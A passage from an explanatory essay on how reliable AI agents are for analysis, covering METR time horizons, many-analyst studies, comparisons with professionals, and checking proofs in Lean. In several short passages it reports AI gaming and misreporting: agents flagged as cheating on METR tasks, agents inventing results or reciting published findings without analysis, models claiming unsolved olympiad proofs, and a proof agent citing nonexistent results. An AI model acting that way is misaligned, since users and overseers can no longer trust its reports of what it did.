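We would expect this if a long task is a chain of steps, any of which can ruin it, and if the agent seldom recovers from a mistake. Bookkeeping can work this way, because each month's opening balances come from the month before. If an agent has a 97% chance of closing any given month without a new error, it has a 69% chance of getting through the year without one. An invoice it records wrongly in February can distort every later balance until someone finds the error. If the agent also compared its ledger with the bank statements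 each month, it could correct some earlier errors and would do better than the rule predicts.

When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The second was 25% of the first, reasonably close to the predicted 32%. The table gives METR's estimates for several models on the larger task set it adopted in January 2026.

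| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 32 minutes | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 10% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Probably at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | At most about 19% |

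All six ratios are below Ord's prediction, most by a wide margin. So agents are less dependable on short tasks than their 50% horizons would suggest if their failure rate were constant.

The choice of curve accounts for some of the gap. METR (2026) found that its standard curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on very easy tasks. Replacing Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled its 80% horizon to more than 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell even though performance improved, which shows how much the figures depend on the shape of the curve. Other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and cut their 50% horizons by up to 35%, which would bring the ratios of 80% to 50% horizons much closer to a third.

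### A falling chance of failure

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant rate more directly by fitting a curve in which the chance of failure can change during a task. In terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's rule, and the chance of failing in the next minute stays constant. If k is below 1, that chance falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and even lower for people, at about 0.37. This finding persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord puts k at about 0.6 for most agents. The table compares k values of 1, 0.6 and 0.37 for workers with the same 50% horizon.

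| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a task one-tenth as long as the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a task four times as long | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | About 1/1,200 | About 1/93,000 |

If k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, which is close to most of METR's estimates. High reliability also becomes much harder to reach. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than 40 seconds.

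The last column shows why such extrapolations should not be taken literally. It implies, absurdly, that people with a 12-hour horizon would fail 1% of tasks lasting half a second. One likely reason is that the human data combine people of different ability, as Ord had pointed out. Those who would fail at almost anything drop out early, and the success rate of the rest then declines more slowly, even if no individual becomes less likely to fail.

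Differences between tasks can have the same effect, and these differences are large in METR's data. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, around GPT-5's 50% horizon on the original tasks, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, it would have always succeeded on fewer than 2% of these tasks. As on AA-AnalystAgent, much of an agent's overall success rate reflects which tasks it gets rather than luck on each one.

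Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

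The available data don't show how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the results about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short. A company that needs 99% reliability can't calculate the 99% horizon from a published 50% horizon, so it has to measure reliability on its own work.

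### How far to trust the horizons

Even the 50% horizons are uncertain for the strongest models, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

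Scoring rules can matter more than the statistics. In June, METR (2026) reported that its time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts it had flagged as cheating. The horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The lower figure is the sensible one for someone who will act on the work, because succeeding by cheating doesn't show that the agent can do the task.

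The rate of improvement is better established. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried different ways of treating the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times could still shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

On METR's plot, horizons have recently doubled about every four months. If this continues at every level of reliability, and the chance of failure is constant throughout a task, agents will become 99% reliable on tasks of a given length about two years after they become 50% reliable on them. If the chance of failure instead falls as the task goes on, with a k of 0.6, the delay is nearly three and a half years. Both estimates depend on an uncertain extrapolation to 99%.

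They also apply mainly to software tasks that a computer can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest evaluations, which include longer and more open-ended work. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Two tasks are a small sample of work that requires judgement, but a policy assessment probably has more in common with them than with repairing a program.

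An organisation can make long work more dependable by dividing it and checking each part. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour job and is equally likely to fail at any point in it. If the job is split into six two-hour parts, the agent has an 89% chance of completing each one. If a reviewer catches every failed part and the agent gets one more attempt at it, the chance of completing the whole job rises from 50% to 93%.

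That calculation assumes the second attempt is independent of the first. On AA-AnalystAgent, about half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers came on questions it got wrong all five times, so another attempt at those would probably have failed too. The reviewer would have needed to correct the agent's interpretation or give the question to someone else.

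## Is it worse than the people who do the work now?

The alternative to unchecked AI analysis would usually be analysis by a person, who may also get it wrong. The AI analysis is the better choice when an error costs less than a certain threshold, which depends on how often people are wrong. In the earlier example, the human error rate was 4% and the threshold was $82,500. At 8% the threshold would be $247,500, and at 10%, the same rate as the AI system's, the cheaper AI analysis would be better whatever an error cost. A firm therefore needs to know how often its own people are wrong, which it may never have measured.

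### Expert teams with the same data

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same records of 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' answers, reported as odds ratios where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

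The teams had to decide, among other things, whether to allow for a player's position and league and for some referees giving more red cards than others. They used 21 different combinations of such variables. None of the analysts' expertise, prior beliefs, or ratings of one another's work readily explained the differences in their results.

Results varied even more on a broader question. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as state pensions and health care. The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models. A little over half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew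 separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it.

If the 77 definite conclusions all answered the same question, at least 23 of them, or 30%, were wrong. But in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses. The data included two main measures of immigration and six of policy support, and immigration might affect support for pensions and for unemployment benefits differently. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer that they wanted to reproduce the common situation in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's point is a good reason not to treat 30% as an error rate. It is less reassuring for clients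 who commission analysis, because they often ask loose questions too and usually hear from only one team.

These studies weaken the claim that AI analysis replaces a rigorous method with an approximate one. The teams used recognised statistical procedures, and once a team had chosen a model, others could check its calculations. But no procedure settled which model to choose. A 95% confidence interval accounts for chance in who answered the survey, but not for the possibility that an equally competent team would have built a different model.

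Written methods still had an advantage. The organisers reran every team's code and found mistakes that changed some of the results, which they couldn't have done with a bare opinion. But they could account for little of the disagreement. They identified 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include, and the main ones together explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates.

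### Errors in working spreadsheets

Many-analyst studies measure disagreement, because nobody knows the right answer. Spreadsheet audits come closer to measuring error, since an auditor can often show that a formula adds up the wrong cells.

The most quoted figure is that 94% of spreadsheets contain an error. According to *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009), it comes from Raymond Panko's review of 13 studies published between 1995 and 2004, which covered 88 spreadsheets. The studies gave a cell error rate for 43 of those spreadsheets, and on average 5.2% of cells were wrong. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) summarises an earlier set of seven audits, which found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but most of the older audits used methods likely to miss the majority of errors. The more recent audits in that set found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets.

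A spreadsheet with thousands of formulas, like a memo with 57 requirements, can be almost entirely right and still fail. But few of the errors may matter. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that two professional auditors whom Panko interviewed each gave figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors. The human error rate could therefore be 94% or 5%, depending on which errors count.

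Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, measured how much errors changed spreadsheet results. They audited 25 spreadsheets from five organisations, discussed each suspected error with the person who had built the spreadsheet, and corrected the real ones to see what changed. Nine spreadsheets had no errors. The other 16 had 117 errors, 47 of which did not affect any result. Of the 66 errors whose effect the researchers could express as a percentage, 19 changed a figure by at least 10%, and four changed one by more than 100%. The largest error was over $100 million.

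The more important spreadsheets were not more accurate. One of the best assigned nurses and doctors to shifts, where a mistake would probably be noticed and do little harm. Some of the worst, at a large financial firm, calculated tax liabilities in the billions of dollars. One small consulting company had no errors in any of its five spreadsheets, so an organisation can't safely assume that its own error rate matches the average. The sample was small, and the volunteers who took part chose which spreadsheets to submit. All these audits are also nearly two decades old or more. But they show that organisations have long acted on analysis that nobody had thoroughly checked.

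### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the many-analyst experiment with AI agents in *When AI Analysts Disagree*. They gave 150 agents built on two Claude models ten years of trading records for a large American investment fund, and asked each to test six hypotheses about the market. Their experiment took 25 hours and cost $1,558. An earlier study on similar questions needed 343 human researchers and about 27 person-years of work.

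The agents also disagreed. Those that measured trading volume in dollars typically found it rising by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it falling by 4.6%. Both can be true, since the same number of shares is worth more when the price rises. But a client who asked whether trading was growing would have received only one of these answers, perhaps without learning that it depended on the choice of measure.

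The human teams made a wider range of choices than the agents. All 150 agents fitted a trend line by the same standard method, whereas 58% of the human teams used an approach based on relative changes. The wording of the agents' instructions may partly explain this. The agents' choices also varied with the underlying model. All the agents built on Claude Opus used one measure of market efficiency, while 87% of those built on Claude Sonnet used another. When Gao and Xiao ran 35 agents from OpenAI on the same task, 34 of them measured volume in shares. A firm that used only those agents would have seen almost perfect agreement and might have mistaken it for evidence that the answer was right.

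Written reviews from other AI agents led 42% of the agents to change a measure but barely reduced their disagreement. Seeing the five top-rated reports reduced it within some groups, mostly because the agents copied the reports. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

Gao and Xiao then used agents to test human work. For ten published studies, the agents listed alternative ways to do the analysis, rejected those they judged invalid and ran the rest. In two of the studies, none of the alternatives supported the published conclusion at the usual level of significance. Only two studies had a main conclusion that held up in more than half of the alternatives. These figures suggest that a single published analysis can look firmer than it is. They don't show that the papers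 are wrong, because experts might disagree with the agents about which alternatives were valid.

The closest match to a human study is *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, in which Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question and data to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each, and compared the results with those of 20 of the original human teams. The share of estimates not significantly different from zero was 59% for people, 61% for Codex and 77% for Claude Code. On most measures of policy support, the agents' estimates were distributed much like the human ones. On this evidence, the agents answered the question about as well as a typical team of social scientists, though nobody knows how well those teams answered it.

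The agents' conclusions were easier to manipulate. Alizadeh and colleagues told them to try several defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. Codex did so in only 5, up from 3. Merely telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policies had little effect on either.

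Other experiments also found that instructions affect results, though they differ on how much a stated belief matters. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the one on red cards. Agents encouraged to look for support for the hypothesis found it more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible had a modest effect. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), however, agents assigned opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions, in fields from public health to biology. Human researchers' beliefs may also influence their results. Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between the two, but according to Alizadeh and colleagues, a later re-analysis of the same data did.

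Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor check each analysis for serious faults, such as invented results or a failure to estimate the requested quantity. Under neutral instructions, 23% of analyses failed. The rate was 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 19% and 29% for the other three models. The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have been lenient towards work like its own. No human team went through the same audit, and these are not the latest models. Still, with 23% of analyses failing, not all the variation between agents comes from reasonable choices.

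*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which tested repeated runs of a single data-analysis task, recommends running any analysis many times, with models from at least two providers. This is affordable with AI, and it would expose some of the disagreement that a client never sees when hiring one human team.

### Professionals compare the results

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI output directly with professional work. People with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and financial analysis. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same field read the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a person. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals' work. *GDPVAL*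 (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025.

That figure is a year old, so it probably understates what current models can do. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI did not report a GDPval result for the much newer GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, but scores it in Elo points, which compare models only with each other. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which by the standard Elo formula means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two.

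Even a comparison with people doesn't measure correctness. Graders could also consider style, layout and relevance. In the original study, GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.1 excelled at presentation and came first overall. A well-designed slide deck with the wrong discount rate could beat a plain one with the right rate, especially if the grader didn't redo the calculation. Graders had limited time to do that, spending an average of 109 minutes on their first assessment of a task, compared with the 404 minutes a professional needed to complete it. They also agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons.

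A win rate doesn't measure either error rate in the earlier formula. A model could win 70% of its comparisons with professionals whether both make almost no mistakes or both make many.

Patwardhan and colleagues came closer to measuring errors by asking other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. Those experts thought GPT-5 had actually done better in about 23% of cases. They rated roughly half of the losing work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and about 29% bad or worse, including about 3% that would be catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If a model lost half of its comparisons and the same share of its losses were catastrophic, about 1.5% of all its work would be catastrophic. That could easily outweigh a small advantage in average quality. But the study doesn't report the same ratings for human work that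 lost, so we can't tell from it whether professionals make catastrophic mistakes less often.

GDPval also helps the models by explaining each task in detail, so nobody has to ask a colleague what the client wants. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Models also won less often on tasks that took people longer.

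### Freelance projects and diagnoses

Agents have done less well on real freelance projects, though they are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do. It measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the rate of either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

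People therefore still outperform AI agents by a clear margin on these projects, but the score is only indirect evidence about analysis. Many of the projects involve design, animation or architecture, and an agent that can't produce a convincing 3D model may still be able to value a company. The speed of the change matters more here, because a manager who rejected AI agents in late 2025 over the 2.5% figure would need to reconsider.

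In medicine, AI can be compared with people on cases that have known answers. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that makes diagnoses by asking questions and ordering tests. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through the same kinds of simulated cases. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

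The emergency cases are the better guide to ordinary practice. A generalist would normally refer one of the very hard cases to a specialist, so the physicians' 36% doesn't represent what a hospital would achieve. A simulation also leaves out much of the job, since real patients forget symptoms, contradict themselves and sometimes get worse while the doctor waits for a test. Still, a lead of 33 percentage points on typical cases is large, and the simulation would have to distort the comparison badly to reverse it.

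### Forecasts

Forecasts can be scored against what happened, so comparing them doesn't depend on simulated cases or graders' tastes. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was too little to distinguish from a tie. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

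Professional forecasters are a demanding standard, and most organisations don't employ any. A company that now relies on a manager's hunch about next year's steel price could therefore get better forecasts from AI, even though the AI team only tied with the professionals. But that team consisted of the ten best systems, and a company that picks one system may do worse. Forecasting questions also specify exactly what counts as a yes. The contest doesn't test the ability to choose which questions to ask, which a strategy team has to do before it can forecast anything.

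Like Meehl's studies of statistical prediction, these comparisons could use outcomes to determine who did better. They also extend his result to systems that find their own evidence, which Burgess's 21-factor method couldn't do.

### Systematic reviews

Systematic reviews follow a written method, whereas most of the work discussed so far relies heavily on experts' unwritten judgement. Researchers who want to know whether a drug works set out in advance what kinds of study they will include, then search the literature, screen every result against their criteria, extract the data and combine them statistically. Two people usually screen independently and then resolve their disagreements. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces such reviews, publishes detailed rules for each stage.

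Cao, Arora and colleagues tested a system called otto-SR on this work in 2025. In screening, it correctly kept 96.7% of the relevant studies, while human reviewers working in pairs kept 81.7%. It correctly rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant ones, compared with 98.1% for the humans. If a search returned 10,000 papers, 100 of them relevant, these rates would mean that otto-SR missed about three relevant papers and the humans about 18, while each wrongly kept around 200. Otto-SR also extracted data more accurately, at 93.1% compared with 79.7% for the humans.

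The researchers then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's journal. This took two days, and they estimated that people would have needed about 12 work-years. In the typical review, the system found two eligible studies that the original authors had probably missed. The new analyses made a result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one. The new conclusions aren't necessarily better, so someone would have to examine the added studies before a doctor changed a prescription.

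Here an AI system replaced the people carrying out a rigorous method, but the method stayed the same. Each decision to include a study refers to a stated criterion, so a sceptic can open the study and check. This meets much of the demand for a sound method, even though nothing guarantees that the language model applies the criteria correctly. These checks don't help with questions that criteria can't settle, such as whether two trials are similar enough to combine.

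Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which set standards for systematic reviews, published a joint position on AI in 2025. They accept its use if it doesn't compromise the rigour of the review. Authors must disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgements. They remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI, and so even for steps that a machine may do more accurately.

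### Different mistakes

The table sets out the direct comparisons.

| Work | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks, GPT-5.2 | AI preferred or tied in 70.9% of comparisons | Experts' preference |
| Freelance projects, Claude Fable 5.2 | AI at least as good in 41.3% of projects | Evaluators' judgement |
| Very hard diagnoses, MAI-DxO | AI 83%, physicians 36% | Known diagnosis |
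| Typical emergency diagnoses, MAI-DxO | AI 80%, physicians 47% | Known diagnosis |
| Forecasts, ten best AI systems | Statistical tie | What happened |
| Finding relevant studies, otto-SR | AI 96.7%, people 81.7% | Stated criteria |

AI systems matched or beat people when the question was precise and the system could get the evidence it needed. They did worse than people on whole freelance projects, and their performance relative to people fell on professional tasks when the request was vague or the work was long. A company can use this pattern to decide where to try AI first. However, the evidence comes from a few comparisons that used different models and standards, and none of them tested work like drafting a safety rule over several months.

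Human and AI analysts can also have similar error rates but make different errors. Human analysts tend to make individual choices, and in the immigration study no two of the 1,261 models the teams submitted were identical. AI analysts have more in common. When Alizadeh and colleagues compared methods across 174 decisions, Claude Code and Codex resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams. This somewhat supports the worry that firms relying on AI may all be wrong at once.

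AI systems also make some mistakes that would be astonishing from a competent person. In trial runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents wrote confident reports with entirely invented results, and others recited the published findings from memory without analysing the data. A manager reviewing a junior analyst's work probably looks for wrong cell references or weak assumptions, and may not think to ask whether the analyst ran the analysis at all.

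Having people and machines do the same task separately can help if they make different errors. Suppose a review team keeps every study that either otto-SR or the human screeners accept. If the two miss studies independently, the team would lose about 0.6% of the relevant ones, compared with 3.3% for the system alone and 18.3% for the people alone. It would also read about twice as many irrelevant papers. The benefit would be smaller if both tend to miss the same studies, such as those with badly written abstracts.

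## Where an exact check exists

Having people repeat an AI system's work is slow, and they may miss the same things the system missed. For some work, a computer program can instead run an exact check, a test that settles whether an output meets a stated specification. If every output has to pass this check, even an agent that is usually wrong can give its user dependable results.

### Many attempts and one check

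Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and that the check accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. The chance that n attempts produce at least one verified result is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If an agent has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct proof, which an exact check can identify. Without the check, the user would have 60 proofs, about 57 of them wrong, and no easy way to tell which. If all 60 attempts fail, the check rejects them all, so the user wastes computing time but isn't misled. In the formula for expected loss, e(1 − c)L, c is 1 for every error that the check covers, so those errors add nothing to the expected loss.

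Some tasks are beyond an agent however often it tries. Suppose it has a 10% chance per attempt on half of a set of theorems and no chance on the other half. Its average is 5%, so the formula would predict verified proofs of 92% of the theorems after 50 attempts at each, but the actual figure would be just under 50%. Someone also has to decide when the agent should give up. The agents in *OEIS Open* (2026), which try to prove or disprove conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, usually stop because they reach a spending cap of $50 or $200 per conjecture.

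### Proof checkers and test suites

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been "exhaustively checked" down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language and proof checker for such proofs. A mathematician or a language model writes both the theorem and its proof as code. Lean executes the proof one step at a time and keeps a list of what remains to be shown. The proof is complete when the list is empty. A small program called the kernel makes the final check, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

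Programmers more often use a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. This check is exact for those inputs but doesn't show whether the program works on others. A payroll program can pass 200 tests and still underpay an employee who changes tax code mid-month. A proof in Lean can sometimes cover every case. An example on Lean's website proves that, for any sorted list, if a certain search reports that a number is missing, the number isn't in the list.

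Incomplete tests are least reliable on hard tasks. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones. If 20% of an agent's programs are correct, then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%, of those that pass are correct. If the task is harder and only 1% of the agent's programs are correct, the figure falls to 17%. More attempts don't help, because they also give incorrect programs more chances to pass.

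### AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's system for joining a language model to Lean. The user supplies a file that states a theorem and has "sorry" where the proof should be. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder for any missing step. In the simplest version of the system, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean tries to compile it, and Gemini uses any error message to make the next edit. If a session ends with a "sorry" still in the file, Gemini adds a note on what it has learned, and a new session starts from there. At the end, a validator confirms that the proof is complete and that the agent hasn't improperly altered the theorem.

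A fuller version lets many copies of the agent share their partial proofs. It can also send single steps to AlphaProof, a specialised program that searches for Lean proofs. Since Lean only checks whether a proof is complete, a cheaper Gemini model ranks the unfinished ones so that the agents can build on the most promising.

The fuller version solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, two of which had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing, excluding the cost of the 344 failures. The simple version later solved the same nine problems, but cost more on the harder ones. Even a perfect check needs a capable model to generate the proofs. When the researchers replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller models, or ran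 AlphaProof alone, they got no solutions.

The failed attempts show how much the check contributed. The agent often put the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved step that restated the theorem, even after being told not to. In several cases it left a step unproved and cited it as an established result, but the researchers found that no such result existed. A human reader might have accepted the reference, whereas Lean still counted the step as unproved.

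Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that one straightforward reason the best reasoning models work is that ordinary software often guides them and verifies their outputs.

### From failed olympiad proofs to the Riemann hypothesis

In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave reasoning models the six problems from that year's US mathematical olympiad and had experts grade the full proofs (*Proof or Bluff?*). The models they tested first all scored below 5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, added soon afterwards, scored about 25%. The models still generally claimed to have solved the problems.

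Four months later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under contest time limits, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think achieved the same score with official certification. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so people still had to read them to check them.

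Human readers also checked OpenAI's May 2026 solution to the unit distance problem. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model disproved this by constructing sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI (2026) reports that it used a general-purpose model without a system for searching through proof strategies, and that the readers were external mathematicians. When Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean had verified the model's results along the way, Bubeck replied that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean".

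Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, credits Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney with verifying the proof. Nine other mathematicians then verified and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They found one part of the AI proof "unnecessarily subtle" and replaced it with a simpler argument. Their version gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough for a disproof because the conjecture rules out any fixed positive δ. Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since raised δ to 0.014. Their reading took expert time but produced a better proof and a clearer idea of why it works. *Beyond the Library* (2026) lists a formalisation of the result in its references, so Lean could later check it too.

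On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he had worked on with Claude, was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper for people to read. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

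The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, and others in the Lean community certified the proof the next day. As the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, they established four things:

1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts in number theory had already examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
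3. The code proves Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The fourth step guards against a bug in Lean itself. Programmers have found and fixed such bugs before, and an AI system that searches long enough for anything Lean will accept might find another. Two of the extra checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false result, provided that standard set theory is sound. Checking was also much faster than reading would have been. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

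Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written in ordinary mathematical language. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems within hours. They still had to argue about whether each problem was real and could be repaired, a kind of argument that Lean avoids.

### Zeilberger's prediction

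In *Theorems for a Price* (1993), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted that mathematics would become "semi-rigorous". Computers would do most of the proving, and complete certainty would be so expensive that mathematicians would often settle for less. He imagined a paper from about 2100 reporting that Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) was true with a probability above 0.99999, and that settling it completely would cost $10 billion.

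Zeilberger was right that computers would prove theorems and that people would quote a price for them, but so far AI has made certainty easier to obtain. After several years, a journal's referees would say only that they were 99% certain of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres. Hales led a team that took more than a decade to produce a formal proof. In September 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem "hardly caused a stir", according to Computational Complexity (2026). The same post mentions that a mathematician, Buckmaster, held back a result because Lean hadn't yet verified it, which is a stricter standard than journals have applied.

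OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 looks rather like semi-rigorous mathematics. Its models spent an average of about three hours on each paper. Only about 45% of the papers came with any Lean code, according to Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By mid-November, authors had retracted three of the others because of a sign error. Three in roughly 400 is a low rate, but it counts only errors found in the first few weeks. Readers of the unchecked papers are relying on approximate performance, without even the probability that Zeilberger expected to see in the abstract.

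### Correct but not understood

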